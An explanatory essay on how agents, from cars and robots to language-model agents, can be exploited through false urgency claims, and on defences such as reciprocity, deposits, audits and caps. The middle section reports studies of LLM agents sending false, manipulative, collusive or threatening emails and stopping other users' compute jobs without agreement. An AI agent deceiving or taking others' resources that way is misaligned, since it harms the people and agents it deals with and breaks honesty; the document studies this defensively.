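| Both | Similar to braking | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic swerving raises the payoff when both drivers go straight from 0 to about 6. Going straight is then no worse than swerving whatever the other driver does, so hardly anyone gave way. There were fewer collisions, but drivers stopped taking turns, and this problem persisted after the researchers switched the assistance off.

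The last row suggests that a yielding agent may be harder to exploit if pushing it to yield delays the other agent. With both systems on, a driver who kept going straight had to stop, then crawl, then swerve, which took longer than swerving voluntarily. Drivers gave way about as often as with braking alone, even though the machine still swerved for them. The drinks robot could finish its turn at the door before making way for a robot that shows no proof of urgency, though it would be wrong to make an ambulance wait.

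With only 15 pairs in each condition, small differences mean little. Both cars in a pair also had the same equipment, so no one in the experiment faced a fully driverless car.

### Learning to cooperate with conditions

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning often study exploitation in a game called Coins. Two agents move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear, and each agent owns one colour. An agent gains 1 point for each coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. A cooperative agent takes only coins of its own colour, while a selfish one takes coins of both colours.

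If both colours are equally common and two agents chasing the same coin are equally likely to reach it first, the average scores for every two coins are as follows.

| Behaviour | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| First cooperates, second is selfish | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both are selfish | 0 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates does worse against a selfish partner than a selfish agent would. The partner earns 1.5 instead of 1, so a partner that learns by trial and error will learn to take everything.

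Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich published a remedy in 2017, which extends the old strategy of tit-for-tat to games with many small moves.

1. Before the game, they train two ways of playing. One maximises the pair's total score, and the other maximises each agent's own.
2. The agent starts with the cooperative one.
3. After each of its partner's moves, it estimates how much more the partner gained than it would have by cooperating, and adds this to a running total.
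4. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for long enough to take back more than the partner gained.
5. It then returns to cooperation.

These agents cooperated with each other, and a selfish partner could gain little from them. The threshold stops them from retaliating over every small lapse.

The third step is the difficult one for yielding. An agent in Coins can see the colour of the coin its partner took, but the drinks robot can't see whether the medicine was urgent. Peysakhovich and Lerer's later method for games with hidden information avoids this problem by using only the agent's own results. The agent cooperates as long as it earns about what mutual cooperation should bring. A caterer could similarly estimate how often its robots would have to wait if every claim were honest, and suspect abuse if they wait far more often. That would reveal widespread abuse but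 not who was responsible, and a week with unusually many urgent deliveries would look the same.

Another approach, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, makes an agent consider how its partner will learn. An ordinary learner treats its partner's current behaviour $\theta_2$ as fixed and improves its own behaviour $\theta_1$. Their agent instead maximises

$$V_1(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2),$$

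where $V_1$ is its expected score and $\Delta\theta_2$ is the partner's next learning step, which itself depends on $\theta_1$. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that gives each player −1 per round for cooperating and −2 for mutual betrayal, pairs of ordinary learners ended up near −2. Pairs that anticipated each other's learning ended up near −1, mostly by playing tit-for-tat.

An agent that yields to every claim teaches its neighbours to make more of them, and this method lets the agent account for this during training. But an exploiter could use the same method to learn to give way just often enough that a simpler agent keeps yielding to it.

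### What language-model agents do to each other

Agents built on language models also mislead each other, even when nobody has told them to. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents, usually four, run competing vending-machine businesses for a year. Each agent is scored on its own profit, and its instructions neither encourage nor forbid deception. Agents can email each other and transfer money or goods.

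Li and colleagues classified 2,583 emails from 20 runs and 13 models. A language model judged each email, and a program checked the email's factual claims against the simulator's records. Of these emails, 12.6% were false, manipulative, collusive or threatening, and every run contained some. The rates were 11.5% and 10.4% when models from two other families were the judges.

False urgency can account for only a small part of this. The definition of manipulation includes "artificial urgency" as an example, but the main results don't count it separately. About 65% of the flagged emails made false statements of fact and about 21% involved collusion, which leaves roughly 45 emails for manipulation and threats together. A false statement of fact could also be a false claim of need, as when an agent with full shelves writes that it has run out, but about 85% of the false statements concerned past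 payments or deliveries.

Li and colleagues also looked for conditions that made such emails more likely. Low stock multiplied the odds by 1.58, which would raise an average 12.6% chance to about 19%. But the estimate fell to 1.36 and 1.31 with the other two judges, and to 1.10 when an email counted only if all three judges flagged it. These three lower estimates are all compatible with no effect. Falling revenue had no detectable effect, so the evidence that need makes agents dishonest is weak.

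The link with the partner's behaviour is stronger. An agent that had received a misaligned email from the same partner among the last five had 1.65 times the odds of sending one itself. Comparing each agent only with itself at other times gave a figure of 1.42. This association doesn't prove that one misaligned email causes another.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures how time pressure affects a related kind of dishonesty, in which sellers make false promises about what they can supply rather than false claims of need. It simulated second-hand markets with 100 agents each, and five models in turn controlled 20 of them for a week. Under ordinary instructions, these agents tried to promise one item to several buyers 71 times. When the instructions added deadlines, such as three sales within five days, the number rose to 107, and it rose for every model. But the deadlines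 mainly made the agents trade more. They agreed 1,921 deals instead of 1,457, so the rate rose only from 4.9 to 5.6 attempts per 100 deals.

In the matching experiments, agents could misreport which places they wanted, and urgency played no part. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* compares its results with experiments on people. In a procedure where lying can't help, agents reported truthfully 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people. In a variant where lying occasionally helps, the figures were 87% for agents and 70% for people. Many agents misreported under the "Boston" procedure, which settles first choices immediately and so puts anyone who honestly lists a popular place and misses it at a disadvantage. Honesty depended heavily on the rules, but Hylland's theorem limits what rules can do about urgency without payment or repetition.

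*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a closer parallel to exaggerated need. Agents report how confident they are, and a coordinator gives more influence to the more confident ones, so an agent may gain by overstating its confidence. The paper proposes scoring agents partly on how their reports change the allocation for others, with only occasional checks on outcomes. An agent can still gain by exaggerating near a hard cut-off, such as the decision about who goes through a door first.

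Paliskara and colleagues found that some agents took resources without making any claim. In their test with a shared computing budget, agents based on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, without agreement or notice. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and those based on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so some takeovers may have freed the budget for more valuable work. The test did not measure false claims of urgency.

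### Reciprocity

The simplest protection is to give way only to those who give way in return. This works only if agents expect to meet again, as in karma schemes, and can retaliate harmlessly. A robot can refuse to let a selfish neighbour into the lift first, but a car can't safely retaliate against a pedestrian by driving on, so cars need outside help, such as traffic signals or enforcement.

Agents also shouldn't judge reciprocity by how often each side yields. A hospital has more emergencies than a caterer, and a caterer's agent that demanded equal turns would refuse to let the hospital's medicine go first in the lift because the hospital had needed it yesterday too. In return for yielding, the caterer needs the hospital's agent to be honest about how urgent its errands are and to wait when they are routine.

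Mistakes are the other danger. Suppose two robots each copy what the other did last time, and one refuses to yield by accident. The other refuses at the next meeting, then the first refuses, and the feud continues until another accident ends it. If each robot instead forgives each refusal with a one-in-three chance, the feud ends after two retaliations on average. More forgiveness ends feuds sooner but lets a selfish neighbour refuse more often without retaliation.

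Many apparent refusals may be accidents of this kind. In Paliskara and colleagues' test of personal assistants, one user in each group made a special request, sometimes for a medical reason. Across the 25 scenarios, 94 to 99% of runs had the request on its way to the agent that placed the order, but only 47 to 67% had it in the text that agent was working from. An agent that retaliated would often have punished a partner that hadn't yet read the message.

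Fixing message delivery worked better. The researchers reran failed cases and blocked each order until the agent had read its waiting messages. Opus 5's agents then honoured the request in 73% of those cases, compared with 46% in reruns without the block. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. The vending-machine emails are another reason for caution, because agents that answer deception with deception can prolong it.

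### Reputation, deposits and complaints

If the drinks robot meets an agent it has never dealt with, it could consult a record that many agents share. Such records work poorly for newcomers and for agents about to leave. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site.

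Their own experiment used agents based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as buyers and sellers. Sellers knew the true quality of their goods, while buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's ratings. The ratings appeared after a delay, so buyers had none in the first rounds. Sellers exploited the system without anyone telling them to. They deceived buyers less when they could attach a "warrant" to a product. A warrant was a deposit that the buyer could claim by paying for a check and proving the advertisement false.

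A hospital could ask for a deposit with each emergency claim that arrives without proof. Suppose the deposit is 41 units, and the agent that gave way can pay 3 units afterwards to have the claim checked. If $f$ is the chance that the claim was false, checking is worthwhile when

$$41f > 3,$$

or when $f$ exceeds about 7%. Claimants with good records would rarely face a check, while those with bad records would face one almost every time. The fee would also discourage a rival from challenging honest claims out of spite. A claimant that can't afford the deposit could owe it until the check is complete, so that an emergency doesn't have to wait for money.

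The reward matters because a false claim usually does too little harm for its victim to complain. A victim that loses 2 units has no reason to put 3 units of effort into a report. A firm that deceives 40 robots once each takes 80 units, and no victim sees a pattern. If all 40 robots report to one place, the pattern is obvious. Reports should lead to an audit before any penalty, since they can be false too.

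Checks can remove most of the profit from cheating. When Wang and colleagues told their agents to exploit other traders, average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent. When they recalculated earnings as if every buyer who inspected an item had noticed any problem and refused it, the increase was only from $17.65 to $18.18. Real inspections would miss some problems, so the true gain from cheating would be somewhere between the two.

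### A limit on giving way

A caterer could also cap what its robots give away, say at five unproven emergency claims a day, or 10 units. This makes the worst day's loss to false claims predictable, but refusing outright every claim past the cap causes large losses too. If real emergencies average two a day and arrive at random, more than five will arrive on about one day in 60. The caterer would lose about 4.5 units a day on average by refusing the extra ones, as much as by yielding to two false claims every day.

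The limit would do far more damage under attack. Someone who wanted to block the hospital's medicine could make five false claims early in the day, and the drinks robot would then refuse every real one until midnight. Separate limits for each principal prevent one firm from using up everyone's allowance. Once the robot reaches a limit, it should still give way, but only to claimants with proof. A sixth claimant, for example, would get the lift if it had a signed order from the pharmacy.

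A firm limit suits ordinary courtesies better. If the drinks robot has let five linen robots go first, it can take the next turn with little risk, because delaying linen by two minutes does very little harm. The limit also protects the robot from starvation when its neighbours' claims are all honest but slightly more urgent than its own.

### A real emergency from an agent with a bad record

All these defences except the firm limit on courtesies face the same objection. A company that has lied many times may one day carry medicine for a patient who really needs it and had no part in the lies, and an agent that relies on the company's record will refuse to give way.

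In the lift, a firm's bad record is almost never a good enough reason for the robot to refuse its emergency claim. Even if only 5% of the firm's past emergency claims were real, that is well above the 1% threshold, so the robot should still give way.

The hospital could instead use the record to penalize a firm after it lies, while keeping its robots' emergency claims at their normal rank. In the lift example, the penalty for lying had to exceed 40 units. Making the firm's robots wait in 21 routine encounters, at 2 units each, would impose a penalty of 42. This would delay the firm's linen but not its medicine. A firm that makes only emergency trips has no routine trips to delay, so it would have to pay the penalty from its deposit.

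An agent with a bad record may not be dishonest. Li and colleagues examined the recorded reasoning behind 131 emails with false statements of fact, and their main judge found no explicit intent to mislead in any of them. The recorded reasoning is a summary, so it may leave out some intent. But the agents rarely checked their facts before writing, and an agent that confuses its own deliveries needs better record-keeping more than punishment.

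The objection is harder to answer when yielding causes a large loss. If the caterer would lose a 500-unit contract by yielding, and a real emergency would lose 600 units by waiting, yielding is worthwhile only when the claim has more than an 83% chance of being real. If the claimant has told the truth half the time, refusing loses 300 units on average instead of 500, but half of those refusals would turn away someone in real need. The robot should ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the claimant's record, such as the pharmacy's signed order, and call whoever runs the lift if there is none. If nobody answers in time, it has to refuse, even though some of the claims it refuses will be true.
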